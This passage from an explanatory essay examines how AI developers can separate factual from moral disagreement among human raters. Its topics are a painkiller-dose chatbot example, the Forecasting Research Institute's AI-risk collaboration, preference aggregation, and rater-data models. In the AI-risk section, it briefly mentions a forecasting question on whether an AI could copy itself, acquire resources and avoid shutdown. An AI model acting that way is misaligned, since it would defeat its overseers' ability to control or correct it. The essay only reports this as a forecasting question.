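| A | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | Accept | 0.4 | Accept |
| B | 10% | 20 | 2 | Reject | 0.4 | Accept |
| C | 1% | 200 | 2 | Reject | 4 | Reject |

B and C cast the same vote, and they would report equally strong objections if the developer asked, since both score 2. But B disagrees with A only about a fact, so B changes sides once they share an estimate. C disagrees with A about a value, so sharing an estimate doesn't change C's vote.

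The difference in values matters only for some estimates of the chance of harm. A and B would switch from accepting the answer to rejecting it at a 5 per cent chance (1/20), and C at 0.5 per cent (1/200). If the chance were 0.1 per cent, all three would accept the answer, and if it were 10 per cent, all three would reject it. Some people don't weigh harms and benefits in this way. A rater who thinks a chatbot must never contribute to an overdose will reject the answer however small the chance, and no finite weight describes that view.

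Shared evidence can also create a disagreement. Suppose a fourth rater, D, gives the harm a weight of 200 but thinks its chance is 0.1 per cent. D scores 0.2 and accepts the answer, as A does. If the evidence then persuaded D that the chance was 2 per cent, D would score 4 and reject the answer, as C does.

### Asking about each part separately

The most direct test is to ask raters separately how likely an outcome is and how much weight it should get. The question about likelihood has to name a specific event, such as a user taking a harmful overdose within a week because of the answer. Otherwise one rater may count only deaths while another counts every call to a poison centre, and their estimates will differ even if they agree about what will happen.

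People rarely think of their values as numbers, so the developer can find the weight more easily by stipulating the facts. The developer can ask, "If two in every hundred of these answers led to an overdose, would you accept them?", then repeat the question with other figures. A rater who switches from yes to no at 5 per cent has a weight of about 20. The main weakness is that raters may not believe the stipulated figure. C might reject the answer at 0.4 per cent because C suspects the real chance is higher, so the developer should also ask what chance C had in mind.

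Researchers who have only a record of what people said can sort the premises of their arguments by type. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk, divided them into definitional, factual, causal and moral.

A second test is to give everyone the same evidence and ask again for both their estimates and their verdicts. If B's estimate falls to 2 per cent and B accepts the answer, B's original objection was factual. If C also adopts 2 per cent but still objects, C's objection is moral. If B's estimate stays at 10 per cent, B was not persuaded by the evidence, and we can't infer anything about B's values from the unchanged verdict. A developer who recorded only the verdicts could not distinguish this last case from C's, because both people still object.

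The third test is to let the parties talk to each other. They may raise considerations the developer didn't think to ask about, but the result is harder to interpret because people can concede out of politeness or refuse to out of pride.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 online workers discuss their disagreements on two tasks. One was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. This second task had official guidelines, and 25 of its sentences had a known answer. The researchers put workers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to argue by text in two rounds. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

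The workers also chose the causes of each disagreement from a list. Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the case. In the researchers' statistical model, if everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. But the workers chose these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree.

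Disagreements in the sarcasm task were no harder to resolve, even though it was supposed to be the subjective task. A developer therefore shouldn't assume from the topic alone that a dispute can't be resolved. On sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed their disagreements were more accurate than those who had only reconsidered their answers or had done so after seeing how others voted. This suggests that the arguments helped, though the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers.

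After discussion, groups sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, and this was more likely when members said a case needed expertise. The workers also had an incentive to agree, because the researchers had offered a bonus if everyone in a group chose the expert's answer. Neither task required a moral judgment. Workers in the sarcasm task complained that they had no definition of sarcasm, so many of their disputes were more like the disagreements over unclear rules in the previous section than a clash of values.

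### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

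The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online and met in pairs every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Outside events partly explain even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the way policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk.

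Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the remaining gap. Misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

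Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent.

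Some of the gap came from their general outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing about a probability once their current estimates are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of a common starting point is doubtful, and these two groups clearly lacked one.

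The participants were estimating a probability, so their answers shouldn't have depended on how bad they thought extinction would be. Their disagreement was therefore about facts, yet eight weeks of discussion barely reduced it. A developer who assumed that any dispute surviving a long discussion must be about values would have misclassified this one. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed said their collaboration had shifted someone's beliefs, 24 per cent said it hadn't and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer.

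Large factual disagreements can also matter less than they seem. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. In terms of the painkiller example, both probabilities were far above that person's switching point.

### Unanimity for opposite reasons

People can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it. Suppose two people, E and F, vote on a developer's proposal to let hospitals set the rule for how its AI answers questions about drug doses. E gains 1 if the hospitals choose a strict rule and loses 1 if they choose a permissive one, and F's gains and losses are the reverse. E is 80 per cent sure that the hospitals will choose a strict rule, and F is 80 per cent sure that they will choose a permissive one. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and both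 vote for it.

E and F can't both be right about the hospitals. If p is the probability of a strict rule, E should expect to gain 2p − 1 and F should expect to gain 1 − 2p. These add to zero, so E and F can't both expect to gain if they agree on p.

People can agree on a choice while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it, which Mongin (2015) calls spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge, because a preference needs reasons behind it and these people's reasons conflict. The bridge might still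 be a good idea, but their agreement isn't evidence for it.

He is criticising the Pareto principle, a basic assumption in economics that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder restriction. They would respect a unanimous preference only if there is some belief that everyone could share and still have that preference. In one of their examples, an inventor gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 per cent. Their deal passes the test because both would still want it if they agreed on either figure, whereas the hospital policy fails.

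The test is deliberately lenient, because people pass if they would agree under some shared belief, even one that nobody holds. A and D, who both accepted the painkiller answer, pass because they would agree at any chance of harm below 0.5 per cent. But if the best estimate is 2 per cent, they might not agree at that figure. A developer with decent evidence should tell everyone the best available figure and see whether they still agree.

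### Combining beliefs and values separately

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) work out what a restricted Pareto principle implies for collective decisions. They begin with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning, so each expects to gain at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 by fighting. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they would not fight.

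Gilboa and his coauthors would therefore apply the principle only to options where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society should be indifferent too. They prove that, if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, the developer should combine people's beliefs and, separately, their values before reaching a verdict, instead of combining people's verdicts.

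A person's beliefs and values can get different weights, and the theorem doesn't determine either weight. If A, B and C count equally in both, their average estimate is 4 per cent and their average weight for the harm is 80, which gives 3.2, a clear rejection. If A and C have much better forecasting records than B, the developer might rely on their estimate of 1 per cent while still counting all three people's values equally. The result is then 0.8, so the collective verdict is to accept, although two of the three voted to reject.

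Averaging people's estimates is not always the best way to use what they know. Mongin gives the example of an urn containing mostly black balls. Suppose 10 per cent are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret, put it back, and estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10 per cent, an observer can infer that both drew white balls and that the total is certainly even, but the average of their estimates is still 10 per cent. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the theorem, whose condition can commit society to preferences that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. Raters should therefore say what their estimates are based on.

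Raters who decline to judge can be spuriously unanimous too. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives one of them 30 and the other −70, depending on the state of the world. Both think the chance that it favours Ann could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent Ann expects to gain 10, and at 20 per cent she expects to lose 50, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Neither can Bob.

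Ann and Bob both withhold judgment on the reform, but anyone who gives their interests equal weight should prefer the status quo, because the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total whichever state occurs. Ann hesitates because the reform would benefit her under some plausible probabilities, and Bob hesitates because it would benefit him under others. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society always had to respect such shared hesitation, it would generally have to adopt one person's values and ignore everyone else's, even if they all consider the same range of probabilities plausible.

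They avoid this result by respecting shared hesitation only when people's values agree on the outcomes at stake. Their second theorem concerns the beliefs that society must then keep. Suppose Ann considers 60 to 80 per cent plausible and Bob considers 20 to 30 per cent plausible. For every pair of figures, one from each range, society must keep at least one figure that lies between them or equals one of them. It couldn't keep only 80 per cent, because 80 doesn't lie between 30 and 60. For a developer, this means that "unsure" answers may hide opposed interests, so raters who choose that option should also say what they are unsure about.

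### Would moral disagreement survive full information?

Some philosophers suspect that most moral disagreement is really about facts and would disappear if everyone knew enough and reasoned well. On that view, C and A must differ about some fact that nobody has identified yet, perhaps what an overdose is like for the victim's family.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked among the Hopi of Arizona for a moral disagreement that didn't come from a disagreement about facts. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he reported that children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults didn't object. He checked whether the Hopi thought that animals felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, and found neither belief. Brandt concluded that the Hopi and their white American neighbours probably differed in their basic attitudes to animal suffering.

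Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that evidence of this kind can't establish a basic moral disagreement. Brandt would have had to show that the two groups understood the children's play in the same way and agreed about every relevant fact, which is extremely hard across cultures. Someone who sees a bird as a pet and someone who sees it as a being with its own place in a religious order may be judging different acts.

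By contrast, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias conclude in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) that some moral disagreements would probably remain without ignorance, self-interest or irrationality. They consider whether these factors could explain the differences researchers have found in attitudes to honour across the United States. In one experiment, employers received a letter from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée's honour. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North, but the regions didn't differ in their responses to an applicant who had stolen cars.

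Nobody has full information, so no experiment can settle whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Moody-Adams is right that failing to find a factual difference doesn't prove there is none. But a developer can't investigate a difference that nobody has identified. If someone proposes that C objects because C has different beliefs about how families suffer, the developer can show A and C the same testimony and ask them again. If C still objects after several such attempts, the developer should treat the disagreement as moral for now, and reopen the question if someone proposes another factual explanation.

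### When values influence beliefs

The tests work best when people form their beliefs independently of their values, but people often don't. B may readily believe a figure of 10 per cent because B dislikes the idea of medical chatbots. New evidence may then have little effect, or B may accept it and find another reason to object. In the AI-risk project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but loyalty to the group could produce the same pattern.

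But even strongly motivated beliefs can respond to evidence. Psychologists have often assumed that people who believe conspiracy theories reject counterevidence because they want to believe. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot gave people evidence tailored to their own theory, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. A developer who wants to test B's estimate should therefore respond to B's own reasons for it instead of giving everyone the same information.

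Asking raters to estimate the number of overdoses before they learn which policy is under discussion may also help, because it gives them less reason to skew the figure. If the true number will become known, the developer can pay them for accuracy. If B accepts every study that finds a high risk and rejects every study that finds a low one, regardless of quality, B's estimate is weak evidence about overdoses, although it may be good evidence that B cares about something the developer hasn't asked about.

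### Track records for beliefs, standing for values

Evidence can show that B's 10 per cent is wrong, but there is no comparable measurement for testing C's weight of 200. The developer should therefore base the estimate of harm on the best available data and, where data are thin, on the forecasts of people who have predicted similar things well, using the competence weights described earlier. C's weight for the harm should count according to C's standing, even if C forecasts poorly.

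Track records are less useful when the prediction is unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. In the 2022 tournament that supplied the sceptics for the AI-risk project, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts predicted 2030. AFP reported in July 2026, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that two companies' systems had scored full marks. Both groups' dates were too late, but the experts were closer. That is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves open how much a forecaster's accuracy about 2030 should count in favour of their forecast for 2100.

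A developer often doesn't need an exact estimate of the chance of harm. If the evidence puts it between 1 and 4 per cent, A and B will accept the painkiller answer and C will reject it, wherever in that range the true figure lies. Research on overdoses that only narrowed the range wouldn't change anyone's vote, and the developer would do better to work out how to decide between people whose values reasonably differ. If the range were 2 to 8 per cent, A and B would accept the answer at the low end and reject it at the high end, so a better study could decide the matter.

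## Finding stable moral differences in rating data

Sharing evidence with C and asking again is a good way to find out whether C's objection is moral, but developers often can't do this because they only have a table of ratings from people who answered once and can no longer be contacted. Some tables can show that raters differ in a lasting way, which is evidence of a moral difference but not proof. The most common kind, in which anonymous raters pick the better of two answers, can't show lasting differences.

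### What an even split conceals

Suppose a hundred raters choose between an answer that states the painkiller dose and one that politely refuses, and they split 50/50. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of one half only when two answers have equal scores, so the reward model learns to score them equally. The scores are the same whether all the raters don't mind either way or fifty strongly want the dose stated and fifty strongly want it withheld, but they describe only the first case well.

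Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such a vote leaves open. Count a vote for the dose as +1 and a vote for the refusal as −1, and let m be one person's average vote over many occasions. A firm supporter has an m of 1, a firm opponent −1, and someone who might as well toss a coin 0. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- μ is the average of m across people.
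- τ is the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

An anonymous forced vote reveals only μ. A 50/50 split gives a μ of 0, which fits a group where everyone wavers (τ = 0, α = 0), two firm camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or a group where nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random (τ = 0, α = 1). More votes of the same kind can't distinguish these cases. Even the 70/30 painkiller vote, where μ is 0.4, is compatible with an α as high as 0.6. Of every 100 voters, 40 would then firmly support the answer and none would object to it, while the other 60 would have no preference and split evenly because they had to choose.

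We can find τ by asking the same people twice. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person's two answers differ with probability (1 − the average of m²)/2. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives exactly τ/2. In the earlier painkiller example, the probabilities were 42 and 18 per cent, so τ is 0.48. This calculation doesn't assume that everyone changes their answer equally often, but two rounds of answers can't show how many people firmly object.

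Repeating a question can't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, so the developer also needs to offer a "neither" option. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that each called for one of three treatments: averaging out noise, tailoring answers to different people, or asking for more detail. Forced votes alone identified the right treatment only slightly more often than chance. Repeats and a "neither" option each helped with some questions, but only the combination reliably identified all three treatments. The simulation assumed that people with no preference choose each answer equally often. If they tend to click the first answer instead, forced votes are even less informative.

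A reward model could instead learn how widely opinions of each answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer an average score r and a spread s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

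Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every average and every spread leaves this probability unchanged, so pairwise votes can't fix the size of either.

Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse labels per answer are enough to recover the average and spread of raters' scores. Suppose half the raters call each of two answers good (a score above 1), but 84 per cent find the first at least acceptable (a score above 0) and only 69 per cent find the second acceptable. Both answers then have an average of 1, but the spread is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. In the experiments, though, the coarse labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the spreads are weak evidence of how far people differ. A wide spread can also come from raters' changing moods.

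### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but is missing from the data used to train the reward model. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, instructions and mood.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose a paragraph about the grant is irrelevant to 80 per cent of users, who each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading it, while the other 20 per cent each gain 20. Including the paragraph produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

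Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of votes an answer wins against each of the others. This ranking ignores how strongly people feel. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. Rater C, who thinks an overdose is 200 times as bad as the benefit is good, casts the same vote as someone who mildly prefers a refusal. Whether C's strength of feeling should carry extra weight is debatable, but a developer who has only these votes can't give it any.

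The developer can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. In their dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two mixed together. Because r² is a ratio, doubling all the scores and spreads doesn't change it, so it avoids the problem that Fang and colleagues describe.

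But the hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which isn't a moral disagreement. The definition also covers random inconsistency, so careless raters would lower r² too.

### Two populations with the same pairwise votes

When there are more than two options, pooled votes on pairs can also hide how a group is divided. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to the painkiller question. Raters in two populations rank three answers: the bare dose, the dose with a warning about overdoses, and a refusal. In one population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the raters rank the bare dose first, the warning second and the refusal last, and the other half rank them in reverse.

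Every pair of answers splits 50/50 in both populations. The difference appears only when raters pick the best of all three. In the mixed population, each answer gets a third of the votes. In the polarised one, the bare dose and the refusal get half each and the warning gets none, although it is nobody's last choice and might make a good compromise.

One common measure of division is the variance of an answer's rank. For an answer a, it equals

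Σ p_ab(1 − p_ab) + Σ (p_abc − p_ab × p_ac),

where p_ab is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and p_abc is the share who rank a first among a, b and c. The first sum covers every rival b, and the second covers every ordered pair of rivals. For the bare dose, the first sum is 0.5 in both populations. The second is 2(1/3 − 1/4), or about 0.17, in the mixed population and 2(1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5, in the polarised one. The variance is therefore 0.67 in one and 1 in the other, and nobody could calculate it without the votes on all three answers.

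Rank variance can understate how strongly a small minority disagrees. In an example with 15 options, Ouaguenouni and colleagues find a variance of 49 for an option that half the population ranks first and half ranks last, but only 9.31 for one that 5 per cent rank first and the rest rank last. Another measure, divisiveness, compares how highly an option is ranked by people who prefer it to a given rival with how highly it is ranked by people who prefer the rival. Divisiveness is 14 in both cases, so it suits a developer looking for small groups with strong views.

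These results concern pooled totals. If the developer instead keeps each rater's choices together, three consistent pairwise choices reveal that rater's whole ranking. Pooled pairs are also enough under some assumptions. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, so a developer who relies on Bradley–Terry has already assumed that the problem doesn't arise. Another is that the answers lie along a known line, such as from permissive to strict, and each rater likes answers less the further they are from that rater's favourite in either direction. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also assume that raters answer without noise, but real raters' answers are noisy.

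### How many raters are enough?

In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In 405 (42.6 per cent) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, the raters were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues think this is because raters draw the line between the two in different places.

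The concentration is less striking than it sounds. Three labels form three possible pairs, so an even spread would already put about a third of the disputes at this boundary. Random slips would also tend to land on a neighbouring label.

The words that raters highlighted to justify their labels provide better evidence. In 58 per cent of the pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had probably read the post properly, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But the same person may also draw the line between offence and hatred differently from day to day.

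Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post aren't enough to separate different thresholds from noise. Suppose a third of all raters firmly consider one post merely offensive, while on another post every rater wavers and says "offensive" one time in three. A panel of three will be divided two-thirds of the time in both cases. Even with three hundred raters answering once each, a developer couldn't distinguish the posts without comparing the same people's answers to other posts or asking them again.

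A bigger panel is less likely to miss a small group. If 10 per cent of people hold a view, 73 per cent of panels of three will include no one who holds it, compared with 4 per cent of panels of thirty. Small panels also give imprecise results. A 2–2 vote is compatible with anything from about 7 to 93 per cent support in the population, while a 200–200 vote narrows the range to roughly 45 to 55 per cent.

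*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning workshop, proposes a model that separately learns which way the population leans on each item and how widely its preferences vary. The result suggests a rule for deciding whether to collect more ratings on an item or preserve the disagreement. On artificial data with known answers, the model was much better than a standard method at ranking items by how much they needed more ratings. On a set of real disputed comparisons, it also made the two estimates less dependent on each other. A preliminary simulation supported the rule.

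The term "value disagreement" overstates what the model finds. If four hundred people with no settled view split 200–200, a developer following the rule would preserve a disagreement that might look quite different next week.

### Does one answer key fit everyone?

When the same raters answer many questions, the developer can look for patterns in who agrees with whom. Cultural consensus theory tests whether a single answer key could explain everyone's answers. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for interviewers who want to learn what a culture knows or believes but don't have the answers themselves.

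The theory assumes that person i knows the answer to any question with probability D_i, their competence, and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, persons i and j then give matching answers with probability M = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/2, so 2M − 1 = D_i D_j. The researcher calculates 2M − 1 for every pair of people and runs a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that could produce these values. If one answer key fits everyone, a single factor should dominate and nobody should have negative competence. A common rule of thumb is that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

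The rule can miss a serious division. In the earlier example, a hundred raters judge a hundred chatbot answers, and thirty strict raters differ from seventy lenient ones only on the 30 answers that give drug doses. Two raters from the same camp always match, so their corrected figure is 1. Raters from opposite camps match on 70 answers, which gives 0.4. The first two factors have sizes of about 77 and 23, a ratio of 3.4, so the data satisfy the rule. The analysis would then estimate the lenient raters' competence at 0.98 and the strict raters' at 0.58, the same error that the Dawid–Skene model produces.

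On the 30 dose answers alone, raters from opposite camps never match, so their corrected agreement is −1. The strict raters' estimated competence is also −1, which is impossible if everyone shares the same answer key. A developer should therefore test one subject at a time, because mixing in uncontroversial questions can hide a split.

Chew and colleagues also look for patterns in who agrees with whom, but they allow each rater to have a different idea of the correct answer. They write rater i's answer to item j on occasion t as

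Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt).

Here μ_j is the shared reading of the item and δ_ij is the rater's lasting departure from it. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the rater's general tendencies (ρ) and temporary influences such as fatigue (σ). A moral difference about drug doses would be part of δ, because it would affect a rater's answers on that subject but not on others.

They applied these ideas to VariErr, in which four raters judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. They modelled the log-odds that judge k accepts rater i's explanation for item j as α + u_i + u_k + u_j + u_ik, where α is a constant and the other terms are the effects of the explanation's author, the judge, the item and the pairing of author and judge. The table gives the variance of each effect.

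| Source of variation | Variance | What a large value would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 1.16 | Some judges accept far more explanations than others |
| Item | 0.94 | Some items are hard for everyone |
| Pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | Some people find each other's reasoning especially convincing or unconvincing |
| Author | 0.02 | Some people write more convincing explanations than others |

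A typical explanation had about a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. The chance was about 76 per cent with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and about 97 per cent with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. Changing the pairing term by one standard deviation in either direction had a smaller effect, moving the chance to about 86 or 94 per cent.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the task better than one shared truth does. Their own criterion doesn't clearly support this. Under that criterion, individual standards should make variation between authors and between pairings much larger than variation between items, but both were much smaller. The large variation between judges shows that some of the four were stricter overall, but not that they read particular items differently. The 16 pairings also include each rater judging their own explanations.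 If people accept their own reasoning more readily than other people's, that alone would create variation between pairings.

### A separate answer key for each group

If one answer key doesn't fit the ratings, the developer could estimate several. Ivey and colleagues do this with NUTMEG, which assumes that each group of raters has its own correct answer to each item. Each rater has a competence θ, the probability of giving the group's answer. The rest of the time the rater is "spamming", which here means answering from habit regardless of the item. NUTMEG searches for the group answers and competences that best explain the data.

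Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, with about 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed and how much the raters spammed. Unlike the older methods, NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers even when the groups often disagreed. Its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one answer key.

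Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. When a group made up 30 per cent of raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92 per cent accuracy. For a group of 10 per cent, even 15 labels per item were not enough. Much of the difficulty is that a random set of five raters has a 59 per cent chance of including nobody from a 10 per cent group. Recruiting more people from that group would be cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

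The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, so real data are a harder test. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real ratings, grouping the raters by gender, age, race or education. NUTMEG helped a classifier predict each group's ratings of politeness, but it did not significantly improve its predictions of offensiveness ratings.

The developer also has to choose the groups beforehand. If the thirty strict raters are spread evenly across age groups, dividing raters by age produces a 70/30 split within every group. NUTMEG would then take the lenient answer as correct for each group and treat the strict raters as spammers. It avoids mistaking a minority for incompetent raters only if the chosen groups match the real division between strict and lenient raters.

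### How well background predicts judgments of harm

Demographic groups are the usual choice because developers can ask people about them. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much these groups explain differences in ratings. A hundred people in the United States rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the requests chosen to include many borderline cases. The researchers also recorded ten demographic characteristics, such as education, political affiliation and experience of online abuse, and measured empathy, moral outlook and personal values.

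Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between requests, which left little for traits to explain.

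People still differed in ways that their traits didn't capture. When the language model GPT-4.1 was given the group's average ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of individuals' ratings for the other 50 were off by 25.4 points on average. When it was given the individual's own ratings instead, the error fell to 19.6 points. Some of this improvement may come from picking up that a person rates everything high. Each person rated each request only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation was noise.

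*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger difference for one conversation. The study analysed 252 people's safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, from the project that produced the DICES datasets. In this conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters judged the reply unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. With so few raters, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points, and Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration.

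Their full analysis used a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of characteristics such as race, gender and age, and of their combinations, while accounting for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same conversation. Race and gender had particularly strong joint effects for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, although only ten raters identified as Indigenous. The team had reviewed raters who disagreed unusually often, kept giving the same answer or worked at an unusual speed, and excluded 31 of them, so it may have removed some people who sincerely disagreed.

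Even in the lynching example, race is a poor guide to an individual's view. A developer who assumed that every Black rater and no White rater found the reply unsafe would be wrong about 16 of the 48 people. Ivey and colleagues report that demographics explain a lot of the disagreement in some datasets and very little in others, so a developer who wants to know people's moral views should ask about them directly.

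### Lasting differences that aren't moral

Suppose repeated questions and patterns of agreement reveal that thirty of a hundred raters consistently reject answers that give drug doses. They may share a moral view, but there are other possible explanations. They may have worked for the same hospital, which forbade staff to give doses by telephone, and be following that rule out of habit. They may have read the same inaccurate article about overdoses. Or they may be pharmacists who know of a risk that the other seventy have missed. Chew and colleagues list similar explanations for their own results, including common guidelines and a division between specialists and novices.

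The developer can't distinguish between these explanations from ratings alone, because all of them predict the same stable answers. But after finding the thirty, the developer can test for unclear wording and factual disagreement with a few of them and a few of the seventy, instead of all hundred.

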